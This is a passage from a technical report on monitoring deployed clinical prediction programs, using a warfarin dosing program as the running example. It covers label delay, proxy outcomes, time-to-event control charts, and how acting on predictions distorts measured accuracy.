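Checking everyone in South Dakota took 878 people to raise an alarm. Random sampling at a constant 0.5% took more than 155,000, and in 152 of the 500 runs it had raised no alarm after 200,000 people. A fixed rule that favoured people with a high predicted chance of error raised no alarm in any run. Its lowest selection probability was 0.05%, which corresponds to a weight of 2,000 and forces the monitor to make very small bets. The error predictor, trained on Californian data, also underestimated the errors in South Dakota.

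The combined rule is the sensible choice for a hospital that can't predict what kind of change it will face. It was almost as fast as the input-triggered rule in South Dakota, but took about twice as long as the label-guided rule when the inputs stayed the same.

The label-guided rule can miss error rates just above the limit. When the error rate rose only to 21.0%, it missed the change in 472 of 500 runs of a million people. Cao had rounded the scores that determine when the rule stops checking, so it tended to stop at any error rate below about 21.9%. A version with different rounding and no cap on the score detected the change in every run, after about 104,000 people on average. A hospital that uses such a rule should test it on error rates slightly above the limit as well as far above it.

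The input-triggered rule leads to a lot of checking even when a change in inputs is harmless. The inputs in Washington, DC, differed from California's about as much as South Dakota's did, but the error rate fell to 14.9%. The rule still requested more than 99.7% of the labels there, and about 99.98% in Alaska, where the change was also harmless. The sampling rate had been set for Californian inputs, so nothing limited the number of requests once the inputs changed. In the 20-hospital network, a new clinic with older patients could similarly increase a team's workload from two records a week to 200, even if the program worked well for the new patients.

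As a remedy, Cao tried a reset in which the rule adopted the new inputs as normal once the labels showed that the error rate was below the limit. In the Washington test at the 0.5% setting, this reduced the share of people checked from 99.85% to 1.9% over the whole period, and to 0.4% by the end. None of the 500 runs raised a false alarm. Cao tried the reset only on the income data. For a hospital, a cap on the number of records checked per week would also limit the workload, but it would slow detection whenever the change turned out to be harmful.

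### When the answers come weeks later

Cao's rules, like most adaptive designs, assume that a label arrives as soon as the monitor requests it. With a label delay of four weeks, the 20-hospital network will make 800 recommendations before the label for the first one arrives. The delay harms adaptive rules more than fixed-interval or random sampling, which choose patients without using earlier labels and so work as before, but with later results.

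*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) studies this problem in models that learn from a continuous flow of data. A typical rule requests labels for the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. The model doesn't change while the first requests are pending, so the rule keeps requesting labels for nearly identical cases. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes the same duplication. In the network, a rule that had started selecting patients on amiodarone could use up a month's checks on them before the first result came back.

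Castellani and colleagues reduced the duplication by filling in each pending label with a guess based on the most similar labelled cases, with more weight on recent ones. This improved their models' accuracy, but in monitoring, the guesses are useful only for choosing whom to check, because an error rate that included them would partly compare the program's doses with assumptions instead of actual outcomes.

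They also found that change detectors based on labels performed poorly when labels were few and late. The detectors either missed the change or reported it after the model had already recovered. In one dataset, the detectors worked well only when the rule obtained more than a quarter of the labels and the delay was under 200 cases.

For their own system, they therefore detected changes from the inputs, then sampled at four times the normal rate and later at half the normal rate to keep the total number of labels the same. With their settings, the high rate lasts for about 143 cases and the low rate for the next 857. In the network, 143 patients arrive in five days, so the high-rate period would end weeks before its first label arrived. The extra labels would still be useful, but they would come too late to help decide whether to continue checking at the high rate.

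With warfarin, an unchecked patient's label usually isn't lost, an advantage these designs don't use. The stable dose stays in the record, and if the hospital has stored the program's recommendation, staff can compare the two doses months later. In Cao's model, a monitor has to decide whether to request each label when the case arrives and can't request it later, but a hospital that becomes suspicious can open the records of everyone treated in the previous six months.

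Checking past records once something looks wrong can remove much of the extra wait. Suppose the error rate in the network rises to 10%. If staff check every patient, the monitor needs about 13 weeks of patients plus four weeks for the last labels to arrive, so it raises the alarm around week 17. If staff check only 1% of patients until something looks wrong in week 17, they can then check all the accumulated records. These include about 340 high-dose patients treated since the error rate rose, which is enough to raise the alarm at about the same time. Staff have to read thousands of records at once, but only after a warning.

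A review of past patients is valid only if their results don't influence which of them the hospital includes. If a pharmacist hears about three underdosed patients in May and therefore chooses to review May, the review will overestimate the error rate. A rule written in advance, such as "all patients since the last full review", prevents this. The review should also include only patients who started at least, say, 12 weeks ago, and should count those without a stable dose as missing. Otherwise its most recent patients will all be people who stabilised quickly.

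A hospital can use the same approach before installing the program by running it on old records. Two years of records from the hospital with ten new patients a week would include about 135 people who needed a high dose, enough for a first test on the day of installation. For a program that uses genetic data, this works only if the hospital genotyped those patients or still has samples to test.

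## Detecting a problem before all outcomes are in

A monitor can get existing labels from old records, but the stable dose for someone who started warfarin last week isn't known yet. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. A monitor can shorten this period by using incomplete follow-up or early signs of trouble, though both can mislead.

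### The parts of the delay

Before a harmful change can be detected from outcomes, a patient has to start treatment, receive a wrong recommendation, and reach a stable dose. Enough other labels also have to arrive to distinguish the errors from chance.

The trial *Genotype-guided versus traditional clinical dosing of warfarin in patients of Asian ancestry* gives realistic figures for the middle step. It counted an INR as stable at the second of two consecutive measurements at least seven days apart. The median time to a stable INR was 36 days in one group and 37 in the other, and the middle half of patients took about 20 to 75 days. Only 77–79% of patients reached a stable INR. If these figures describe everyone who starts treatment, a quarter of labels arrive within three weeks, half within five weeks and three quarters within eleven weeks, while 22% never arrive.

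The table applies this pattern to the 20-hospital network, which starts 200 patients a week, and to a single hospital that starts ten a week. In both cases, the error rate among the 13% of patients who need a high dose jumps above the 5% limit, and the alarm threshold is 1,000, as in the previous section.

| | Network, jump to 20% | Network, jump to 10% | One hospital, jump to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
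| Average wait for the first wrong recommendation | 1 day | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| High-dose labels needed for an alarm | 49 | 334 | 49 |
| Time to alarm if every label arrived at once | 2 weeks | 13 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Time to alarm if labels arrive as in the trial | 7 weeks | 21 weeks | 53 weeks |

Label delay matters most where evidence builds up quickly, as in the network, where it more than triples the time to detect a jump to 20%. In the single hospital, most of the wait comes from having few patients, and most of the extra 15 weeks comes from labels that never arrive.

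These times are also optimistic, because labels for patients who started before the change keep arriving after it. In the first five weeks after the change, the network receives about 100 high-dose labels, but only about 26 of them are for patients who started after it. If the error rate rose from 2% to 20%, the rate among those 100 labels would be under 7%. The monitor should therefore store each patient's start date and be able to group labels by it.

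### Patients whose labels arrive first

Sorting by start date exposes another problem. The first labels from any group of patients come from those who stabilised quickly. *The effect of the VKORC1 promoter variant on warfarin responsiveness*, a Saudi cohort study, compared 602 people new to warfarin by their version of a marker in the VKORC1 gene. By day 10, 61% of those with two copies of the high-dose version had a stable INR, compared with 82% of those with none. If 100 patients from each of these two groups started on the same day, those with two high-dose copies would supply only 43% of the labels available on day 10.

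Patients who need a low dose can also take a long time to reach a stable dose. According to the review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, those with the slow CYP2C9 variants take 95 days on average. The early labels therefore cover too few of the patients that the two specifications protect.

That alone would only make the test slower. The test becomes biased if, among patients who need a high dose, those with a wrong recommendation take longer to stabilise than the others. This is plausible, since a patient who starts on too low a dose needs more corrections. *Pharmacogenetics-Based versus Conventional Dosing of Warfarin*, a meta-analysis, pooled six trials with 1,212 participants and found that gene-guided dosing shortened the time to a maintenance dose by about nine days. The trials disagreed considerably, and the Asian trial found no difference, so the size of the effect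 in any one hospital is uncertain.

Suppose 100 high-dose patients started five weeks ago and the program recommended "low" for ten of them. Half of the other 90 now have a label, but only two of the ten do. The observed error rate is therefore two in 47, or 4.3%, when the true rate is 10%. By week 12, 70 of the 90 and seven of the ten might have labels, which gives 9.1%. Comparing this month's patients with last year's will therefore show an improvement that later disappears.

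The error is harder to spot with outcomes such as bleeding or a hospital visit than with a missing stable dose, which leaves a blank, because a patient whose event has not yet been recorded looks the same in the data as one who stayed well. Amorocho-Morales, Parra Guevara and colleagues (2026), in *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction*, tested a heart-attack model on 5,602 people from another insurer by comparing predicted with recorded heart attacks. They warn that a shortfall in recorded events could reflect slow administrative coding as well as a healthier population. If a monitoring system counted that shortfall as an improvement, its results would look best just after a change, when many events have yet to be recorded.

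### Waiting, weighting and counting partial follow-up

The simplest remedy is to wait the same time for everyone. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes a package of monitoring charts, defines the outcome as 1 if the patient had a bad result within C days and 0 otherwise. A CUSUM of these outcomes, called a Bernoulli CUSUM, adds each patient when the C days are over. With a wait of 12 weeks, the warfarin network would not count a dose that settled in week 3 until week 12, so patients who settle quickly and those who settle slowly would enter together, though patients who never stabilise would still be missing. The network would detect the jump to 20% after about 14 weeks instead of seven, and the jump to 10% after about 28 instead of 21.

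Weighting avoids the wait. If half of all patients have a label after five weeks, each label from a five-week-old group counts twice. In the example above, though, this turns two errors in 47 into four in 94, which is still 4.3%. The weights have to reflect the fact that wrong recommendations take longer to reveal themselves. If only a fifth of those patients have a label by week five, each of the two errors should count five times:

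(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 45 × 2) = 10%

The hospital has to learn the two delay patterns from earlier patients with complete follow-up. At an error rate of 2%, the whole network produces about 27 errors a year, so the delay pattern for errors, which matters more, is less certain. That pattern can also change, for example if clinics start seeing patients more often, and the weights would then introduce a new bias.

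The third option is to count partial follow-up directly. In statistics, time-to-event methods do this by asking how many events should have occurred by now, given how long each patient has been under observation. Suppose 1% of hip implants normally fail in their first year, at an even pace. A hospital with 900 patients, each followed for four months, should have seen about three failures:

900 × 1/3 × 1% = 3

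A chart that waits a year would not yet include any of these patients.

Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, built a chart of this kind that also estimates how much worse the hospital has become. If N is the number of failures and Λ the number expected, then for patients from a given starting point onward the chart calculates

N × ln(N/Λ) − (N − Λ)

when N exceeds Λ, and zero otherwise. It tries every possible starting patient and keeps the largest value. With 12 failures where three were expected, the result is 12 × ln 4 − 9, or about 7.6. In their main application the alarm limit was 6.8, which they chose to keep the chance of a false alarm in six years at 5%.

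A test of the new chart used data on hip replacements at 97 Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2019. Among hospitals flagged in the first three years by the Dutch registry's usual method, a yearly comparison of one-year failure rates, the new chart signaled a median of 17 months earlier. Much of that gain came from checking monthly. A fairer comparison is with a Bernoulli CUSUM that was also checked monthly but waited a year for each patient's outcome. The new chart signaled a median of nine months earlier than the Bernoulli CUSUM, and an older time-to-event chart, which assumes in advance that the failure rate has doubled, signaled a median of seven months earlier than the Bernoulli CUSUM.

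Both time-to-event charts missed two of the hospitals that the yearly method had flagged, and the medians exclude those hospitals. One chart also flagged one hospital that the yearly method had not, and the other flagged two. Nobody knows which hospitals had a problem, so these disagreements may not be mistakes by the charts. For one of the missed hospitals, the authors suspect the year-long methods were at fault because they ignored when patients died. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor, 2019) models death separately for hip implants, because a patient who has died can't have the implant replaced.

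In simulations, the older chart was fastest when the researchers had correctly guessed a small increase in the failure rate. When the rate tripled, the new chart detected the change in an average of 52 days, compared with 75 and 65 days for older charts set for increases of 40% and 80%. But the new chart was unstable without a cap on its estimate. In the Dutch data, a single failure a day or two after surgery almost always triggered an alarm, so Gomon and colleagues limited the estimated increase to six times the normal rate. In small simulated hospitals, the uncapped chart had less power than the Bernoulli CUSUM.

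*The STRAND Chart* (Grigg, 2018) describes a Bernoulli CUSUM that records each failure when it happens and provisionally counts every other patient as a success. This deliberately understates failures, since some of those patients may still fail. The chart reacts faster than one that waits for complete follow-up, but more slowly than one that counts partial follow-up properly. Grigg also points out that plotting failures by the date they occur can spread out a cluster of failures among patients treated at about the same time, which is another reason to keep start dates.

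Longer follow-up can still speed up detection. In the simulations in *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time*, following patients for 90 days instead of 30 reduced the detection delay for a large change by an average of 26 observations. If a chart can include patients only after their full follow-up, the longer period leads to earlier detection only where 26 patients take more than 60 days to arrive.

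For warfarin, time-to-event charts suit bleeds, clots and INRs above 4 better than stable doses, because the charts need an event with a date. A hospital could define such an event for doses by following everyone for whom the program recommended "low" and recording when the prescribed dose first reached 49 mg a week. It could use past patients to estimate how many such cases to expect after two, four or eight weeks. This chart would measure errors among "low" recommendations, whereas the specification concerns errors among patients who need a high dose. It would also count patients whose doctors raised the dose above what the patient needed, so it is better as an early warning than as a test of the specification.

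### Early INR results and dose changes

A proxy is an earlier measurement that stands in for the missing label. For warfarin, the obvious proxies are the first few INR results and the changes clinicians make in response. Even the best of the equations mentioned earlier, which add several days of INR results to genetic and clinical details, explains only 58% of the variation in stable dose. Its typical error is therefore √0.42, or about 65%, of the error from guessing the average dose for every patient. Estimates this rough can't be used to judge a single recommendation near a cut-off, but they could reveal a large change across hundreds of patients.

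Part of that accuracy comes from information the dosing program already has. If the program and the proxy both use the two standard genes, both will be wrong about a patient with an untested variant. Monitoring requires information about the patient's actual response to the drug, which the INR adds.

An INR is hard to interpret without the dose that produced it. *The Genetic Polymorphisms of CYP2C9 and VKORC1 in the Saudi Population* found that genotype strongly affected the stable dose but had no significant effect on INR. Good care should produce this result, because clinicians adjust each patient's dose to reach a target INR. A patient on 20 mg a week and one on 50 mg can both have an INR of 2.5, so a monitor that tracked only INRs could miss a large shift in the doses patients need.

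The INR divided by the daily warfarin dose can give an early sign of a problem. In *Interaction between warfarin and short-term intravenous amiodarone in intensive care unit patients*, this ratio rose in 10 of 11 heart surgery patients after they received amiodarone, peaking after a median of five days. If the network began treating many more patients on amiodarone, the ratio could show the effect weeks before their doses settled.

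A proxy based on early dose changes can fail badly when patients start the antibiotic rifampin, which makes the liver break warfarin down faster but can take two weeks to reach its full effect. The review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* describes eight patients already on warfarin who started rifampin. Their dose fell by a median of 38% in the first week, but their new steady dose, reached after a median of 30 days, was 165% higher than the original. A patient on 28 mg a week who followed both medians would go down to about 17 mg and then up to 74 mg. The early change would put this patient in the "low" category, but the eventual label would be "high". Eight patients are very few, and some of them did not have the early fall. But if a tuberculosis clinic joined the network, the proxy could indicate the wrong direction of dose change for the same patients who had changed the error rate.

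A proxy can also change when the program's errors have not. *A multi-factorial analysis of response to warfarin in a UK prospective cohort*, a study of 711 people starting the drug, found that the size of the starting dose, alcohol and other medicines all affected the first INR response. If a hospital switched to larger first doses, early INRs would rise even though patients' stable doses and the program's errors stayed the same.

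A hospital can test a proxy on old records by counting how many of the program's known errors the proxy would have caught by, say, day 10. The result applies to patients like those in the records. If the patient population shifts, only new labels can show whether the proxy still works.

### Early signals in hospital studies

Some early signals describe only the program and its data, not the patient's response. George, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, monitored a model that predicted whether a cancer patient would visit an emergency department within 30 days. It ran on live data at a US cancer hospital for 77 days, but clinicians did not see its predictions. On the last day, outcomes were complete only for predictions from the first 47 days.

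They divided their weekly checks into two groups. Leading indicators are available as soon as the model makes a prediction, and they are the number of predictions, the average predicted risk, and changes in the inputs. Lagging indicators can be calculated only after the outcome is known. These include the share of patients who visited the emergency department, the accuracy of the predicted risks, and the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

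During two weeks in May 2022, the number of predictions and the average predicted risk fell sharply, while the measure of input change rose. The cause was an outage in the feed from the hospital's records, which left the model with incomplete data. George and colleagues think they would probably have missed the problem if they had monitored only performance. The leading indicators worked well here, but they are best at finding faults like a broken data feed.

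Among the lagging indicators, the overall AUC fell from 0.80 in testing to 0.76, within the allowed drop of 0.10. For Hispanic patients it fell from 0.81 to 0.71, right at that limit, although the estimate is less certain because the group is smaller. Averaging the inputs over all patients would probably not reveal such a difference.

Their measure of input change was the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the share of patients in each category before and after. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares, then adds the results. Suppose the share of warfarin patients taking amiodarone tripled from 5% to 15%:

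0.10 × ln(0.15/0.05) − 0.10 × ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.12

Solozobov reports that industry commonly treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, a rule of thumb with no known error rate. By that rule, tripling the use of a drug that cuts the required dose by about a fifth would not trigger a warning.

A longer study followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, chose systems whose software and decision thresholds stayed the same throughout, so that any decline had to come from their surroundings. Each set of three figures covers testing before deployment, the first six months of use and the period after that:

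| What the system predicts | Usual label delay | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

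The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks have the right spread. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the system's high risks are too high and its low risks too low. In the systems for intensive care and sepsis, the slope fell noticeably while the AUC hardly changed. The same pattern would be a problem for Bastani's program because its thresholds apply to the forest's scores. If those scores became too extreme, more wrong recommendations would pass the thresholds, even if the forest still ranked patients correctly.

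Measuring calibration also requires outcome labels, so Kopanitsa looked for signals that don't. Missing inputs were the most consistent signal. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more of the expected inputs were missing, with standardised coefficients from −0.42 to −0.21. The missing inputs were often recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not come back when the system ran. For changes in patient demographics, the coefficients were only −0.06 to −0.03, and chance could explain them. The signals changed before calibration declined or at the same time.

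Kopanitsa therefore recommends using such signals as warnings and outcomes to confirm them. This is sensible, but the evidence is only associations in four systems at one organisation. The study did not set an alarm level and count how many warnings were false or how many weeks they saved. For a warfarin program, the equivalent signals would be the share of patients whose genetic results arrive before the first dose and the share with a complete drug list. Both are easy to track, but neither would change if more patients had a gene variant that the laboratory doesn't test for.

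### Correcting guessed labels with true ones

If a proxy is informative but biased, a small number of true labels can measure the bias. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in prediction-powered risk monitoring. A second model guesses the labels of many cases, and the monitor corrects the resulting error rate with cases for which it has both the guess and the truth. For one time step, the estimate is

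η × G + T − η × C

- G is the average loss on unlabelled cases, judged by the guessed labels.
- T is the average loss on labelled cases, judged by the true labels.
- C is the average loss on those same labelled cases, judged by the guessed labels.
- η sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

In the warfarin network, a guess could come from the INR and dose on day 10. The monitor would have to count errors among all patients, because it can't know which unlabelled patients need a high dose. Suppose the guesses indicate that the program wrongly recommended "low" for six of 1,000 unlabelled patients, or 0.6%. Among 400 labelled patients, the guesses indicate two such errors (0.5%), but the true labels show four (1.0%). With η set to 1, the estimate is

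0.6% + 1.0% − 0.5% = 1.1%

As calculated earlier, a 5% error rate among high-dose patients corresponds to 0.65% of all patients. The corrected estimate is above this limit, although the guesses alone would put the program just within it. To raise an alarm, the monitor computes a lower bound on the running average of these estimates, as in the supervised method described earlier.

Like Cao's adjusted loss in the previous section, the estimate is correct on average even if the guesses are poor, provided η depends only on earlier data. Good guesses reduce the estimate's random variation. Zhang and colleagues calculate the best η from how closely the guessed and true losses vary together, so if the guesses were uninformative, η would be near zero and the monitor would rely almost entirely on true labels.

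The tests used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the true error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and the supervised monitor at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none. In a test on a language model answering questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500 and the supervised monitor at about step 530. The guesses shortened the delay by a fifth in the image task and an eighth in the language task. Better guesses led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest of five guessing models and at step 450 with the strongest.

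All of this requires some true labels from every time step. The correction assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, and label delay breaks that assumption. Nobody who started warfarin this week has a stable dose yet, so the 400 labelled patients in the example must have started earlier. Suppose the tuberculosis clinic has joined since then and the true error rate has risen to 3%. The proxy error rate might still be only 0.6%, because early dose changes make the proxy inaccurate in patients on rifampin. The correction should now be 2.4 percentage points, but the correction calculated from the older patients is still 0.5, so the estimate stays at 1.1%.

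The few recent patients who already have labels would not solve this, because they are the ones who stabilised quickly. The network could apply the method to patients who started 12 weeks ago, checking a random sample of their records and predicting the outcomes of the rest. This would save staff time and give a more precise estimate, but the estimate would still describe the program's performance 12 weeks ago.

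### Monitors that use no true labels after deployment

Other monitoring methods rely on assumptions in place of the missing labels. Schirmer and colleagues estimate errors from unlabelled cases, but Zhang and colleagues note that this method's guarantee depends on assumptions about the error rates of the model that supplies the guesses. A related method by Amoukou and colleagues assumes that the deployed model is well calibrated. Nobody can check either assumption on new cases without labels.

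A widely used tool, NannyML, estimates error rates by assuming that the model's scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose that, of 1,000 warfarin patients, the program recommends "high" for 50, and the forest gave those 50 an average score of 0.06 for "low". If the scores are accurate, about three of the 50 need a low dose. Adding up the "low" scores of all 1,000 patients gives an expected 330 who need one. The estimated error rate, meaning the share of patients needing a low dose who are recommended "high", is 3/330, or 0.9%. The hospital can calculate this on the day of the recommendations.

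Now suppose many of these patients have untested CYP2C9 variants, and 20 of the 50 need a low dose. The true error rate is about 6%, but the forest's inputs and scores are the same as before, so the estimate is still 0.9%. As Solozobov explains, confidence-based estimates usually become too optimistic when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. The method also relies on calibration, which was the first thing to deteriorate in Kopanitsa's four hospital systems.

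Solozobov tested a combination of label-free signals on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial changes and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected the inputs but missed the one that altered only which transactions were fraudulent, because no method that uses only the inputs can detect such a change. An early INR has an advantage here, despite its faults, because it measures the patient's response to the drug, which was not available to the program on day one.

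## When the recommendation affects the outcome used to judge it

Hospitals mostly predict outcomes that clinicians then try to prevent, so a prediction can change the outcome that a monitor later uses to judge it. Researchers call this performativity. It affects the stable dose of warfarin less than most outcomes, including those that sepsis alerts predict.

### A useful alert that seems to decay

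Suppose a hospital has a program that warns clinicians when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital first runs it on 1,000 patients without showing anyone the warnings. The program flags 100 patients, and 60 of them develop sepsis, as do 20 of the other 900.

The hospital then switches the warnings on. Among the next 1,000 patients, who are just as ill, clinicians treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients. If those 80 are typical of the flagged patients, 48 would have developed sepsis, and a treatment that works three times out of four prevents 36 of those cases.

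| | Warnings hidden | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 60% | 24% |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 75% | 55% |
| AUC, using only flagged or not flagged | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The program is as accurate as before and 36 patients have avoided sepsis, but the record shows 36 more false alarms. A monitor that compared the two columns would report that the program had become much worse.

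Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published model based on hospital records and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions never changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with the bad outcome usually had lower scores than patients without it, which happened here because treatment had prevented the outcome in the high scorers. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital could respond to such a drop by abandoning a model that works. The result first appeared in a 2025 article, *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*.

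The same effect may explain part of the decline in calibration that Kopanitsa found in the sepsis and intensive-care systems, because successful treatment of high-risk patients makes their predicted risks look too high.

### A prediction that comes true because people act on it

Acting on a prediction can also make a harmful program look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre decides to treat only patients who, according to a model, will live another six months. This rule favours patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

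The numbers in this example are invented. When the centre gave everyone radiotherapy, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones were alive after six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the 100 with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The new policy withholds it from them, so 20 more patients die. The model had predicted these deaths, so its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

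Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on whom clinicians treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one:

| What the model predicts, and whom clinicians now treat | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
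| A bad outcome; patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome; patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome; patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome; patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The sepsis alert belongs in the first row of the table and the radiotherapy model in the last. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models rose even with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1. The table applies only if the patient population stays the same. If a distribution shift occurs at the same time, a fall in AUC could come from either the shift or the recommendations' effect on outcomes.

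Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, is no more reliable as a guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same simple case, a model can be perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatments or if the changes did not affect the outcome.

### How far warfarin escapes

A sepsis alert can change whether the patient gets sepsis. A warfarin recommendation changes the first dose, but clinicians then adjust the dose until the INR reaches its target. If they adjust it well, a patient who needs 50 mg a week should end up near 50 mg whether they start on 20 or 60 mg.

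The evidence broadly supports this, although adjustment is often slow and incomplete. *Optimal Strategies to Select Warfarin Dose for Thai Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* reports a median starting dose of 1.5 mg a day and a median stable dose of 2.57 mg, so clinicians did not leave most patients on their starting dose. Patients who started on 1 to 1.5 mg reached their target INR after a median of 101 days, compared with 77 days for those who started on 3 mg or more. The researchers did not assign these doses at random, so frailer patients may have received the lower ones. If the lower starting doses did cause the delay, a program that recommends too low a dose also delays the label that would show the dose was too low.

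Clinicians don't always adjust the dose when the INR is off target. *Quality of anticoagulation management with warfarin among outpatients in a tertiary hospital* found that clinicians at a hospital in Addis Ababa left the dose unchanged after 35% of low INRs and 33% of high ones, and changed it in the wrong direction after another 14% of each. *Drug-related problems and potential contributing factors*, a study of patients with deep vein clots, found no change after half of the low INRs. Leaving the dose alone can be sensible if the INR is barely out of range. It mostly delays the label under a strict definition of stability, but it can make an unsuitable dose the label under the loose definition mentioned earlier, which accepted an INR between 1.7 and 4.

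Even after careful adjustment, the starting dose has some influence on the final dose, because several doses can suit one patient. For example, a patient's INR might stay in range on anything from 44 to 54 mg a week. If the program recommends "low" and the clinician starts at 20 mg, the clinician raises the dose until the INR reaches 2 and may stop at 44 mg, which makes the label "medium". If the program recommends "high" and the clinician starts at 60 mg, the clinician lowers the dose to 54 mg and the label is "high". Neither recommendation counts as an error.

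This matters only for patients whose acceptable doses lie on both sides of a cut-off, but a few such patients can change a test result, as in the earlier example of two patients near 49 mg. Anchoring tends to move patients across the cut-off in the program's favour, whereas random noise in the labels can move them either way.

The INR at which the patient settled offers a partial correction. If the dose rises by 11% for each 0.5 of INR, as in the 2008 dosing equation, a patient who settled on 46 mg with an average INR of 2.1 would need about 50 mg to reach 2.5, the middle of the range:

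46 × 1.11^(0.4/0.5) ≈ 50

That measure puts the patient in the "high" category. The correction is rough, but applying it to every patient would show whether the test result depends on where clinicians stopped.

It is unclear how common anchoring is. At the University of Illinois hospital, clinicians choose the first dose themselves, and software warns them if it differs by more than 20% from a calculated dose, which they are free to reject. Sharabiani, Nutescu and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach towards Minimizing the Risk of Misdosing Warfarin Initiation Doses*, studied 150 patients there who had reached a stable dose, and found that including the clinician's first dose improved their prediction of the final one. They suggest that clinicians were considering something the equations omit. Anchoring would produce the same pattern, and the study did not investigate the cause. The study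 was also small, with about 45 patients in the test group if the common doses were split as described.

A bad first dose can also remove the patient from the data. In *Determinants of the Over-Anticoagulation Response during Warfarin Initiation Therapy in Asian Patients*, 59% of patients given a standard starting dose had an INR of 4 or more in the early weeks, compared with 29% of those whose dose was based on their genes. Starting doses were similar in patients who reached an INR of 4 and those who did not, but the first group needed less warfarin, which suggests that the mismatch between dose and need was the problem. *Anticoagulation quality with warfarin therapy, and associated factors among adult outpatients* reports that 13 of the 19 patients who bled had an INR above range at the time. Some patients who bleed stop taking warfarin and never get a label. A wrong recommendation can cause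 this only if a clinician follows it, so more of the program's errors may be missing from the data as clinicians come to trust it.

### The prediction, the dose and the patient's health

Comparing the recommendation with the stable dose tests only the prediction. It doesn't show which dose the patient received or whether the patient was harmed. Suppose the program recommends "low" for a patient who needs 52 mg a week, but the clinician sees the mistake and starts at 50 mg. The monitor correctly counts an error, even though the patient wasn't underdosed. If the program had correctly recommended "high" and the clinician had ignored it, the monitor would count a success even if the patient then had a clot.

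*A Randomized Trial of Pharmacogenetic Warfarin Dosing in Naïve Patients* measured prediction accuracy, dosing quality and clinical outcomes separately. The researchers judged the predictions by comparing predicted with actual maintenance doses. They judged dosing quality by counting out-of-range INRs and calculating the time each patient spent in range over the first 19 days. They also recorded bleeds and clots during the first 30 days. Results on one measure need not carry over to another. In *Genotype-guided versus traditional clinical dosing of warfarin in patients of Asian ancestry*, patients in the gene-guided group spent 60% of the time in range and those in the traditional group 57%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

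The distinction affects which recommendations the monitor should score. In the earlier network example, the program made eight errors among 128 high-dose patients. Suppose clinicians overrode 28 of the 128 recommendations, including six of the errors. Only two of the 100 recommendations they followed were then errors, but this 2% rate reflects the program and its clinicians together. The program's own error rate is still 6.25%, which the monitor can measure only if it also scores the overridden recommendations.

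If clinicians later came to trust the program and overrode only one of eight such errors, seven patients instead of two would start on a low dose. The measured error rate would stay at 6.25%, because the predictions would be no worse. The hospital would also have to track the doses given to notice the extra risk.

### Monitoring criteria that allow for feedback

For outcomes that treatment can prevent, a monitor has to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, work through the monitoring choices for a program that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The program estimates each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment after five days. The clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book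 the appointment.

They compare three criteria that such a program could have to meet:

- **Average accuracy.** Among all patients predicted to return, the share who would do so stays above a threshold, and likewise for those predicted not to return.
- **Accuracy in subgroups.** The same holds within each group of patients named in advance.
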